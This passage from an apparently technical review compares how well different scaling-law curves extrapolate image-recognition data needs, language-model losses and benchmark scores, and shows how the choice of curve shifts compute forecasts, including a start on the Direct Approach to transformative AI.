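| Arctangent | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Logarithmic | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Algebraic root | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

With one round, relying on any of the three optimistic curves meant collecting less than half of the required data for its worst target. Extra rounds help because each one shortens the remaining extrapolation. The correction in the last column raises the target score slightly, by a margin chosen so that the same procedure would have met every target on CIFAR10, a smaller dataset. It works well over five rounds, but with one round it can lead to collecting far too much data. On nuScenes segmentation, it raised the power law's lowest ratio from 0.58 to about 25.

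If only one round of data collection is left, Mahmood and colleagues suggest fitting many curves and using the smallest and largest estimates as bounds. With eight curves, the bounds contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time for image classification, and 88% of the time for 3D detection on nuScenes when the starting set was 10% of the data. However, the average bounds in the nuScenes case ran from 0.56 to 31 times the true requirement, which is too wide for setting most budgets.

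The bounds may not contain the true answer, because the curves may all be wrong in the same direction. When the target was the score for a single object type in nuScenes, nearly all the curves, including the arctangent, were too optimistic for most types.

### When the early results bend

Whether a fitted curve underestimates or overestimates the data needed also depends on which part of the learning curve it was fitted to. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) built on this work but started from far less data, often one to five images per class. In that range the error rate falls slowly at first and then faster. A power law fitted to the slow part extends its shallow slope, so it overestimates the data needed, by a factor of 12 in the paper's main example. In the ImageNet simulations, the power law had underestimated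 the data needed.

Their remedy is a piecewise power law. With v as the accuracy, written as a fraction, and N as the number of images where the curve changes form:

ln(1 − v) = θ₁ + θ₂·ln n + θ₃·(ln n)² for n up to N

ln(1 − v) = θ₄ + θ₅·ln n for larger n

The two parts must meet smoothly, which fixes θ₅ at θ₂ + 2θ₃·ln N and leaves four free constants. The slope of the whole extrapolation therefore depends on N. Many values of N fit the small runs with low error, so those runs do not determine N. Jain and colleagues estimate N with a separate model trained on learning curves from other datasets.

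In the main example, the piecewise law reduced the estimate of the data needed from 12 times the true requirement to 1.9 times. Limiting the first round of data collection to the range where the fit was still fairly certain, then refitting, reduced it to 1.2 times. Averaged over 16 classification datasets, the piecewise law's error in predicting accuracy was 37% lower than the power law's.

On Caltech256, the piecewise law's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.0 for the arctangent and 10.3 for the power law. But on CUB200, a set of bird photographs, the power law was more accurate, with an error of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for the piecewise law and 14.1 for the arctangent. Choosing N with hindsight would have cut the piecewise law's error on CUB200 to 0.7 points, so the formula could describe that curve well, but the bend was hard to locate.

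Other bounded scores can rise in two phases. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fitted several curves to the ROC AUC of models that make predictions from tables of data. This score is 0.5 for random rankings and 1 for perfect ones. A single logistic curve could not follow both phases, but two other formulas could. A power law combined with a logistic term predicted withheld results better than the single logistic curve, but its extrapolation rose above a reference curve fitted to all the configurations. The sum of two logistic curves had the lowest fitting error, and its extrapolation stayed below the reference.

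### Three ways to predict a language model's score

Language-model developers want to forecast scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The simplest method fits a sigmoid to the score against the logarithm of compute. A two-step method predicts a loss from compute with an offset power law, then converts that loss into a score, usually with a sigmoid. A third method fits a different curve directly to the scores.

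The two-step method is attractive because loss improves smoothly even while accuracy is stuck near chance. But any error in the predicted loss is multiplied by the slope of the curve that maps loss to accuracy. For a sigmoid running from 0 to 100% with steepness k, that slope is k/4 at the midpoint. If k is 10 per nat, an error of 0.02 nats there becomes an error of 5 points in accuracy. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the second step can also be unstable, because the fitted sigmoid depends on the starting values used in the fit.

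*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared two-step and direct methods on the same runs at Apple. Its direct law is the power law in log accuracy from the example above. For multiple-choice tests, the score was first rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. Each method was fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, at 20 tokens per parameter, and tested on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

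| Method | Average error on larger runs (points) | R² on fitted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law in log accuracy | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-step, linear second step | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-step, logistic second step | 4.7 | 0.974 |

The two-step errors were about three times those of the simple direct law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors that compound between the steps, and write that the two-step methods often fitted the training runs better. On average, though, the table shows that they fitted worse, so a poorer fit may explain part of the gap.

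The two direct laws were much more evenly matched, with each having the lower error on six of 12 benchmarks. Both had their largest average error on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, where the simple law missed by 5.6 points and the broken power law by 8.1.

These results apply only to scores that have already begun to rise. When fitting the simple law, Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task.

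Similar choices arise in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used a sigmoid with a fitted ceiling and found that the fits were more stable when they left out the earliest part of training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted a sigmoid-type curve and a straight line, both against the logarithm of compute. Both matched the observed scores well. A straight line must eventually pass 100%, but that does not show where it starts to fail. The paper extended both fits from 200 training steps to 350, which is only a quarter of an order of magnitude.

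### Scores close to zero

Accuracies near zero barely constrain a fitted sigmoid. Suppose one model scores 0.5% and a model one step larger scores 1%. Extending the sigmoid by five more steps of the same size gives a forecast of 25%. If the second model had scored 2%, the forecast would be 96%, yet a one-point difference is well within the noise of a short test. This is a practical example of the ambiguity of flat stretches that *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* discusses.

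van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found real cases of this. Using the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family, a sigmoid predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on AIME, a maths competition. It scored 12%.

The Delphi models were trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and the largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A sigmoid fitted to the three smallest models predicted too high a score for the largest, while one fitted to all models up to 10^20 FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low. When the fit included models up to 10^22 FLOP, the prediction was still 12 points too low.

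The two-step method did no better when van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both steps to small models. It predicted a score of almost zero at every scale because the second step was fitted only to near-zero scores. They also tried fitting the second step to 11 stronger models from other developers. This produced a good sigmoid, but the largest Delphi model lay near its steepest part, where small errors in the predicted loss caused large errors in the predicted score. A developer training the world's strongest model would also have no stronger models to use for the fit.

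Their own solution is to make the test easier by controlled amounts. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the size of this hint, H. They then fit one sigmoid-type law to all the scores, in which compute and hints both add to the same sum:

P = max(F, P₀ + (P₁ − P₀)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

σ is the standard sigmoid, and F is a floor for models that cannot yet do the task. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. With help from a stronger model, a law fitted to Delphi models up to 10^20 FLOP predicted the score at 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points. Across all model families and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points.

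The hints have to reveal differences in ability. If a hint gives the answer with probability H, every model that scores zero without help gets the same hinted score, so the extra measurements add nothing. The forecasts also depend on the type of hint. On Delphi, beyond about ten times the fitted compute, forecasts were too low when the hints hid random words of the solution and too high when they cut the solution short. Averaging the two forecasts worked fairly well, but as with the image-recognition curves, that depends on the errors having opposite signs. Only Delphi was designed as a series for studying scale, so the results for the other families are harder to interpret.

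### How many tasks have a trend to extrapolate?

All these methods assume that the score follows some regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this for 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. In 18 tasks (39%), the score followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, usually its exponential. In the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify.

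The trends also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared scores on CoQA, a question-answering test, for models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. The collection that looked better changed depending on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. On Commonsense QA, scores rose and fell across the models in one published study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

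Krajewski and colleagues cite this work as an example of the view they dispute, but the two results are compatible. The low errors Krajewski's team report show that some benchmark scores are predictable. The 39% counts tasks that fit one family of curves, and a sudden S-shaped rise counts as irregular even though a sigmoid might describe it. Krajewski's team chose 12 popular benchmarks, trained all their models with one recipe and left out scores near chance when fitting their law. When they switched the training data to C4, the models scored at chance on the maths and code tests, so there was no trend to fit. A developer can check whether a score has risen clearly above chance before extrapolating it, but a dangerous or valuable ability that small models lack entirely would fail that check.

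## Have larger runs shown which form extrapolates best?

Held-out runs have shown that some forms extrapolate poorly, but no form has consistently done best. Pure power laws usually predict loss badly. Among forms that include a loss floor, the most accurate one depends on the data, the fitting method and often which team ran the test. Most tests also extrapolated to only about ten times the size of the largest fitted run, while developers sometimes extrapolate a thousandfold or more.

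### M1 to M4

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) compared how well four forms extrapolate. Three were older, and the fourth was M4, their own saturating form, described earlier. In these forms, x is usually the number of training examples, and y is a loss or an error rate.

| Label | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = a·x^(−b) | Pure power law |
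| M2 | y = a·x^(−b) + c | Offset power law |
| M3 | y = a·(1/x + d)^b | Power law that levels off at a·d^b |
| M4 | (y − c)/(y₀ − y)^α = a·x^(−b) | Flat near y₀, then falling, then level at c |

M4 reduces to the offset law when α is zero, and a larger α keeps the curve near the guessing level, y₀, for longer. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reported that M4 extrapolated more accurately than earlier methods in image classification, translation and language modelling.

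They also released their measurements, which later teams have used as a benchmark. The benchmark has 72 image curves and 20 language curves. Each image curve tracks one network's error rate on a recognition task as the number of pretraining images grows. The language curves cover translation loss, language-model loss and error rates on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests.

### The broken power law

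Caballero and colleagues used this benchmark to test their broken power law. They fitted it to the smaller training sets, predicted the results for the larger ones and scored the predictions by the root mean squared log error:

RMSLE = √(average of (ln ŷ − ln y)²)

Here ŷ is the predicted value and y the measured one. An RMSLE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 1%.

The broken power law had the lowest error on 50 of the 72 image curves (69%), and M4 came second with 10. On language, the broken power law had the lowest error on 15 of the 20 curves (75%), and no other form was best on more than two.

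There are several reasons to be careful with these percentages. Caballero and colleagues were testing their own form. The 72 image curves come from only six networks and four image datasets, so they are far from independent tests. Most of the curves also cover the region around a single break. If a curve has an earlier break, Caballero and colleagues suggest dropping the smallest runs and fitting the rest with one break. This is a reasonable way to forecast, but it means the comparison rarely tested whether the form could extrapolate well when another break lay beyond the data.

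The broken power law also extrapolated much worse than a rival form on some curves. On one Caltech101 task, its RMSLE was 0.204, compared with 0.135 for a pure power law. Caballero and colleagues suggest that in such cases the fitted runs ended near or before a break and were too few to distinguish a break from noise.

A few of their tests extrapolated to more than ten times the scale of the fitted runs. In one group, they used seven smaller versions of GPT-3 to predict the largest version's test scores. But they chose tasks on which seven points were enough for a good forecast, and they say results on many other tasks varied too much between runs. They also plotted only the broken power law in these tests, so the results do not show whether M2 or M4 would have done as well.

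### The same contest run by another team

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* repeated the comparison with the same five forms. The table gives the average RMSLE multiplied by 100, which is roughly a percentage error. The fifth column averages the per-curve results that Caballero and colleagues published.

| Curves | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Broken, Caballero's fit | Broken, second team's fit |
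|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72) | 10.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Translation loss (5) | 22.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Language-model loss (5) | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| BIG-Bench error rate (10) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

For M1 to M4, the averages in the two papers agree almost exactly. For the broken power law, the second paper reports errors on the language curves about twice as large as the first's, which moves the formula from first place to last on BIG-Bench. Both papers used the same formula and data, so the difference probably comes from the fitting. A broken power law has more constants than the other forms, and the forecaster must also decide how many breaks to allow and which runs to leave out.

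The pure power law was by far the worst form on language-model loss, and nearly all of its error came from leaving out the floor. The other forms differed from one another by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, much less than they did on the image curves.

The second team also tested the forms on 192 curves from ColPret, a large collection of language-model training results. M4 had the lowest error of the five at 4.1%, followed by the offset law at 5.5%. The broken power law had the highest, at 10.0%.

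### Does the stated uncertainty cover the outcome?

The Bayesian paper's own method, NSL-PFN, is a neural network that extrapolates without choosing one formula. It was trained on 1.6 million artificial curves. Some follow M3 or M4 throughout, some have up to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. Given the first part of a real curve, the network returns a probability distribution for each later point.

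Its central forecasts were more accurate than those of the five fitted forms on most of the data. Its average error was 2.8% on the image curves and 2.7% on ColPret. On language-model loss, however, its error was 0.13%, slightly higher than the errors of M2 and M4. The authors suggest that these curves are so simple that allowing for more complicated shapes makes the forecast worse.

Forecasts are well calibrated if their ranges contain the outcome as often as stated, so that 90% ranges contain it 90% of the time. The paper measures calibration with the mean squared gap between each range's stated probability and how often the outcome fell within that range. A perfect score is 0, and ranges that never contained the outcome would score about 0.33.

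| Curves | NSL-PFN | M4 with Bayesian fitting | Broken power law with Bayesian fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.077 |
| Language | 0.115 | 0.163 | 0.124 |
| ColPret | 0.062 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| Curves that fall, rise and fall | 0.083 | 0.194 | 0.207 |

NSL-PFN had the best score on three of the four sets, but its stated and actual frequencies still typically differed by 23 to 34 percentage points (the square roots of 0.051 and 0.115). Part of that gap may be noise, since some curves have only a few points to predict. The score also doesn't distinguish ranges that were too narrow from ones that were too wide. On this evidence, developers can't assume that a stated 90% range will contain the outcome 90% of the time.

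The ranges also leave out an important risk, that a falling curve will break again after the cut-off. When an artificial curve had several falling stretches, the authors always placed the cut-off in the last one, because they considered later breaks too hard to predict. The network therefore learned that a falling curve has no further breaks. They also adjusted the artificial curves by hand to resemble real ones from various fields, which probably helped on this benchmark but might not help on a new kind of curve.

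### Several quantities at once

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several quantities that change together, such as model size, amount of data and number of training steps. Its formula also has terms for overfitting and for training settings that are too high, both of which can make a curve turn upwards.

The new form extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks (61%) and 8 of 9 language tasks (89%). Only two of its five rivals came from other researchers: the additive law and an extension of it for repeated data by Muennighoff and colleagues. Neither was best on any task. The extension had errors above 20% on every image task, but it was designed for language-model loss, so these errors are little evidence of how well it predicts that loss. The comparison did not include the coupled law, the Farseer law or M4.

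The other three rivals were simplified versions of the new form, and one of them extrapolated best on each remaining task. The paper proves that, with enough breaks, all four versions can match the same curves equally closely, but their extrapolations differed greatly. On common-sense reasoning tests for one recurrent network, the simplest version had an RMSLE of 0.265 and the full form had one of 0.012. With a limited number of constants, each version produces some shapes more easily than others, and those shapes determine how it extrapolates.

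Caballero, Jaini and colleagues tested longer extrapolations on a toy problem in which a small network must learn whether four particular bits out of 40 contain an odd number of ones. The network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred steps. The form predicted results about ten times beyond the fitted runs in several quantities at once. These tests used averages over more than 100 seeds. But a simulation without noise showed that the forecast worked past a break only if some fitted runs came close enough to the break. Caballero's team had found the same limit for four-digit addition.

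### Models trained on repeated data

Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text several times. The additive law has no way to represent this, because it does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed the form

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

D is the number of different training examples, and T is the total number the model sees, counting repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms of h represent too small a model, too little training, and overfitting, which gets worse when a large model has little data. When h is small and the overfitting term is negligible, the form is close to the additive law.

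Bryant and Liu fitted this form and five rivals to nine sets of runs. For each set, they held out roughly the top tenth of runs by compute in one test and by amount of data in another. Their form had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 tests. The table gives the errors, as RMSLE times 100, for the highest-compute runs in five published sets of language-model runs, each named after its source.

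| Form | Chinchilla | Muennighoff | Gadre | Porian | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive law | 2.3 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| Muennighoff's extension | 1.9 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| M4 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| Broken power law | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Farseer law | 1.5 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 8.4 | 0.7 |
| Bryant and Liu's form | 0.8 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

M4 and the broken power law did well in the image comparisons but had larger errors than the additive law on all five sets. Both take a single input, whereas model size and amount of data vary separately in these runs. Their larger errors therefore reflect the missing second input at least as much as the shapes of their curves.

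On its own grid of training runs, the Farseer law had a third of the additive law's error. Videau and colleagues had found the Farseer law less accurate than the additive law on that grid, so this result supports the explanation that the problem was how they fitted it. Bryant and Liu did not include the coupled law, which was the most accurate in most of the tests by Videau and colleagues. Nobody has yet shown whether the Farseer law or the coupled law is better on the same held-out runs.

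Bryant and Liu refitted every form to 200 random resamples of the training runs and counted how often their form beat each rival. They report that its wins are significant at p < 0.001. But all the resamples come from the same runs and the held-out runs never change, so more resamples would make the p-value smaller without adding any evidence about larger models. One of the two comparisons their form lost was also on the kind of problem it was designed for, small language models trained repeatedly on a collection of simple stories. On the highest-compute runs there, its error was 18.3%, compared with 7.9% for Muennighoff's extension.

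A paper from October 2026 prefers yet another form. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained models with 30 to 398 million parameters on up to 400 million different tokens, mostly for 2 to 64 passes through the data. They considered the forms by Bryant and Liu and by two other teams, and generally got the best fit from one by Lovelace and colleagues:

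L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·R)^β + P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes. With one pass, the last term is zero, which leaves the additive law.

Baron and colleagues also found that, for a dataset of 100 million tokens, the law predicts that the lowest achievable loss stops falling at about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and then rises. A developer could always leave the extra compute unused, so a rise means that the recommended way of using it is poor. Earlier studies missed this problem because they used only small compute budgets, at which the loss was still falling.

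They traced the rise to the training recipe. Earlier teams had used the same values at every scale for settings such as weight decay, which restrains the growth of a model's parameters. Baron and colleagues adjusted these settings with scale and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. These changes lowered the loss from 3.35 to 3.27 with 10^19 FLOP, and the loss fell below 3.20 with 10^20 FLOP. A law fitted to one recipe can therefore describe that recipe correctly and still be wrong about what more compute can achieve.

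### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI made the best-known successful forecast. It fitted an offset power law to much smaller runs and predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, with high accuracy. OpenAI measured this loss on its internal codebase, which was not in the training data.

This forecast is better evidence than a comparison on old results, because nobody could adjust the formula to match the result. It shows that an offset law can extrapolate accurately far beyond the runs it was fitted to when a developer controls the training recipe. But it covers a single run on one kind of text, and companies are more likely to publicise forecasts that succeed.

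OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss also does not show that other forms would have failed. Caballero and colleagues later took the points from OpenAI's published graph and fitted a broken power law to runs with less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and their curve also predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's forecast because they already knew GPT-4's loss, but at least one rival form is consistent with the result. To rule out the others, someone would have to fit them to the same small runs and show that they predict GPT-4's loss inaccurately.

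### How far the tests reached

The table gives the distance from the largest fitted run to the furthest held-out one, including tests from earlier sections.

| Test | Quantity extended | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, code models | Compute | About 2 times | Farseer law beat the additive law |
| Bryant and Liu, handwritten digits | Different images | At most 6 times | Additive law had the lowest error |
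| Krajewski and colleagues, test scores | Compute | 6.7 times | Power law in log accuracy had the lowest average error |
| Mahmood and colleagues, ImageNet | Images | Up to 10 times | Arctangent had the lowest error |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | Compute | About 10 times | Coupled law had the lowest error |
| Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, toy problem | Several at once | About 10 times in each | New form was accurate |
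| Caballero and colleagues, GPT-3 scores | Parameters | Over 10 times | Broken power law was accurate on selected tasks |
| Baron and colleagues, repeated data | Compute | Up to 12 times | Recommended settings worked well |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, Delphi | Compute | 1,000 times | Law with hints was within 3 points |
| *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* | Compute | Up to 1,024 times | Additive law missed by about 9% |
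| Caballero and colleagues, GPT-4 loss | Compute | Over 100,000 times | Broken power law was accurate after the fact |

The extrapolation distances are not strictly comparable, because ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens together take a hundred times the compute. Caballero and colleagues also present their tests that extrapolate more than tenfold as special cases, which suggests that most of the benchmark curves extrapolate less far.

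Developers extrapolate much further with these laws. The largest Llama 3 model, for example, used 3,800 times the compute of the largest runs in its published scaling study. Only three rows in the table cover extrapolations near or beyond that distance, and none of them compares several of the leading forms for loss.

### Does a win near the data carry over?

The form that predicts best at ten times the compute of the fitted runs can be less accurate than its rivals at a thousand times. In the constructed example from earlier, the runs go up to 10^21 FLOP, and a sharp break at 10^22 FLOP steepens the curve.

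| Training compute (FLOP) | True loss | Forecast with floor 1.7 | Forecast with floor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.34 | 2.35 (+0.4%) | 2.30 (−1.8%) |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 2.03 (+6%) | 1.87 (−2%) |

The forecast with a floor of 1.7 is clearly better at 10^22 FLOP and would win a contest scored at that scale, but at 10^24 FLOP its error is about three times the rival's. The rival is better there only by luck, because its floor is too low and the curve happens to steepen.

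Short extrapolations are more useful for ruling out forms than for choosing one. If a form misses by 5% at ten times the compute, as the additive law did on SK-Grid, it will probably do worse further out unless a later change in the curve cancels the error. A miss of less than 1% shows only that the form works at that distance. The best way to learn more from existing runs is to refit every form to progressively smaller subsets and predict the same large run each time. If a form's error grows steadily as the distance to that run increases, its forecast for a further thousandfold increase in compute deserves little trust, even if it was the most accurate at ten times.

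## What does the disagreement do to forecasts of the compute needed?

For a target just beyond the fitted runs, the choice of curve moves the date in a compute forecast by weeks or months. For a target a thousand times further out in compute, it can move the date by years. If the target is close to one curve's floor, that curve may put it decades later than a rival does, or predict that no amount of compute will reach it. Two published forecasts show this, but in both, other assumptions mattered about as much as the curve.

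### From a curve to a date

To forecast when AI will reach some ability, a forecaster first chooses a loss or test score that stands for that ability. The next step is to invert the fitted curve, which gives the compute C at which it reaches the target. The last is to estimate when developers will be able to afford that much. If the largest run today uses C₀ and this grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

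t = ln(C/C₀)/ln g

If two curves give values of C that differ by a factor of R, their dates are ln R/ln g years apart, whatever the starting point.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

Growth in training compute could slow for several reasons. Some of it comes from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs will reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Without further lengthening, compute growth of 5 times a year would fall to about 3.6 times. The top companies have also been taking a rising share of the world's AI chips. Once that share stops rising, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production. The computing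 power of chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5 times a year. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which improves by about 1.49 times a year.

The table applies these four rates to compute ratios from earlier sections. The years are a calculation and do not appear in the sources.

| Compute ratio | Source of the ratio | 5× a year | 3.6× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.49× a year |
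|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Mlodozeniec and Frei, narrowest of four real sets | 1.6 years | 2.1 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 25 | Additive and coupled laws on SK-Grid | 2.0 years | 2.5 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| 75 | Mlodozeniec and Frei, artificial data | 2.7 years | 3.4 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| 146 | Mlodozeniec and Frei, widest of four real sets | 3.1 years | 3.9 | 5.4 | 12.5 |

The gap between the two predicted dates depends on how fast compute grows between them. If growth is fast until the earlier date and slow afterwards, the gap is as long as if growth had been slow throughout. For a run that a developer can already afford, the ratio between the two compute forecasts is a difference in cost, not in time.

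### Targets close to a floor

In the earlier constructed example, the curves with floors of 1.7 and 1.2 fit the same runs almost equally well. The table shows how their compute forecasts change as the target loss approaches 1.7.

| Target loss | Compute, floor 1.7 | Compute, floor 1.2 | Ratio | Gap at 5× a year | Gap at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 9 | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
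| 1.9 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 40 | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 1.8 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 960 | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.75 | 2.7 × 10^29 | 6.2 × 10^24 | 44,000 | 6.6 years | 11.7 years |
| 1.7 | Never | 1.5 × 10^25 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

On the first curve, halving the distance to the floor always takes about 100 times the compute, or 2.9 years at the current growth rate. The second curve is still far from its own floor, so the same reductions in loss take much less compute. Forecasts for demanding targets therefore depend heavily on the fitted floor.

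### Benchmark targets under two curves

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, examined 1,058 papers to find how the error rates of published models depended on the compute used to train them, and fitted two kinds of curve. In the polynomial form, the required compute is a power of 1/error. For ImageNet the power was about 14, so halving the error takes about 16,000 times the compute. In the exponential form, 1/error rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The published ImageNet coefficients imply that each increase of 1 in 1/error multiplies the required compute by about 14. Cutting the error from 5% to 1% raises 1/error from 20 to 100, so it multiplies the compute by that factor 80 times over.

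The two forms fitted about equally well. On ImageNet, R² was 0.45 for the polynomial and 0.48 for the exponential. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, R² was 0.68 for the polynomial and 0.76 for the exponential. On each of the other three benchmarks, the two values were within 0.03 of each other. The R² values are not strictly comparable, because the two forms transform the error rate differently. Each fit used only 13 to 33 models.

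Thompson and colleagues reported both sets of projections. The table converts their compute figures from billions of operations to FLOP.

| Benchmark and error rate in 2020 | Target error | Compute, polynomial | Cost, polynomial | Compute, exponential | Cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, images (11.5%) | 5% | 10^28 | $10^11 | 10^36 | $10^19 |
| | 1% | 10^37 | $10^20 | 10^129 | $10^112 |
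| MS COCO, object detection (46.7%) | 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 | 10^38 | $10^21 |
| | 10% | 10^53 | $10^36 | 10^116 | $10^99 |
| SQuAD, questions (4.6%) | 2% | 10^24 | $10^7 | 10^32 | $10^15 |
| | 1% | 10^27 | $10^10 | 10^49 | $10^32 |
| CoNLL 2003, names in text (6.5%) | 2% | 10^52 | $10^35 | 10^91 | $10^74 |
| | 1% | 10^70 | $10^53 | 10^190 | $10^173 |
| WMT 2014, English to French (54.4%) | 30% | 10^32 | $10^15 | 10^39 | $10^22 |
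| | 10% | 10^52 | $10^35 | 10^116 | $10^100 |

Most of these targets were unaffordable under either form, since world output is about $10^14 a year. For a few, affordability depended on the form. Reaching 2% error on SQuAD, for example, would cost $10 million under the polynomial and ten times annual world output under the exponential.

Thompson and colleagues cite roughly tenfold annual growth in the compute used by the largest systems from 2012 to 2019. At that rate, ImageNet models would reach 5% error in about five years under the polynomial and 13 under the exponential. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a magazine version in IEEE Spectrum, suggested that recent gains pointed to 5% error by 2025, and that training such a system would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021).

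Thompson and colleagues presented the projections as a measure of how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend these sums. They also made the stronger claim that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends".

### What happened by 2022

The paper's 2022 revision lists the best scores two years after the original. Four of the benchmarks still use the same measure, so each curve can be used to estimate the compute needed for the improvement. The estimates below are interpolated from the projections above, which are rounded to whole powers of ten, so any estimate could be wrong by a factor of several.

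| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Error in 2022 | Implied cost, polynomial | Implied cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 9.0% | $30 million | $600 million |
| MS COCO | 46.7% | 36.7% | $80 billion | $70 trillion |
| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 5.4% | $5 billion | $200 billion |
| WMT 2014 | 54.4% | 53.6% | $20,000 | $20,000 |

For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of any kind in 2023 would cost $61 million. The polynomial's figure for ImageNet is plausible, but the exponential's is probably too high. The translation scores hardly changed, so they can't be used to test either curve. Both curves gave costs that were far too high for MS COCO and CoNLL. The polynomial overestimated the cost on MS COCO by a factor of roughly a thousand or more, an error about as large as the gap between the two curves.

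Better methods are the most likely reason. Both curves describe what happens as compute grows if methods improve no faster than they did among the published models. The fits were also weak. In the polynomial fit, compute explained only 29% of the variation on MS COCO, and many papers gave only rough information about their hardware. Noise in the compute figures flattens the fitted slope, and a slope that is too flat makes the estimated compute requirement enormous.

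Thompson and colleagues also refitted the ImageNet curve in the 2022 version, using more models and a fuller count of training operations. Their earlier fit, which used the operations in a single pass through the network, gave a power of 9, and the new one gave 12.5. Halving the error would take about 500 times the compute under the first fit and 5,800 times under the second. If compute grows fivefold a year, reaching those levels would take 3.9 and 5.4 years. The new fit has an R² of 71%, but its 95% interval for the compute needed to halve the error runs from 1,500 to 17,500 times, a range of more than a factor of ten.

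### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used a loss law to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI calls their method the Direct Approach. It assumes that a model can do scientific work if its papers are indistinguishable from those of human scientists. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* presents the estimate as an upper bound, since a model might be very capable without imitating people this closely.

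In simplified form, the calculation runs as follows:

1. If the floor E is the true entropy of text, the excess loss L − E measures how much evidence each token gives that a model wrote it.
2. An ideal judge who starts with even odds needs about ln 9 = 2.2 nats of evidence to be 90% sure, and so about 2.2/(L − E) tokens.
3. Human judges are slower and need φ times as many.
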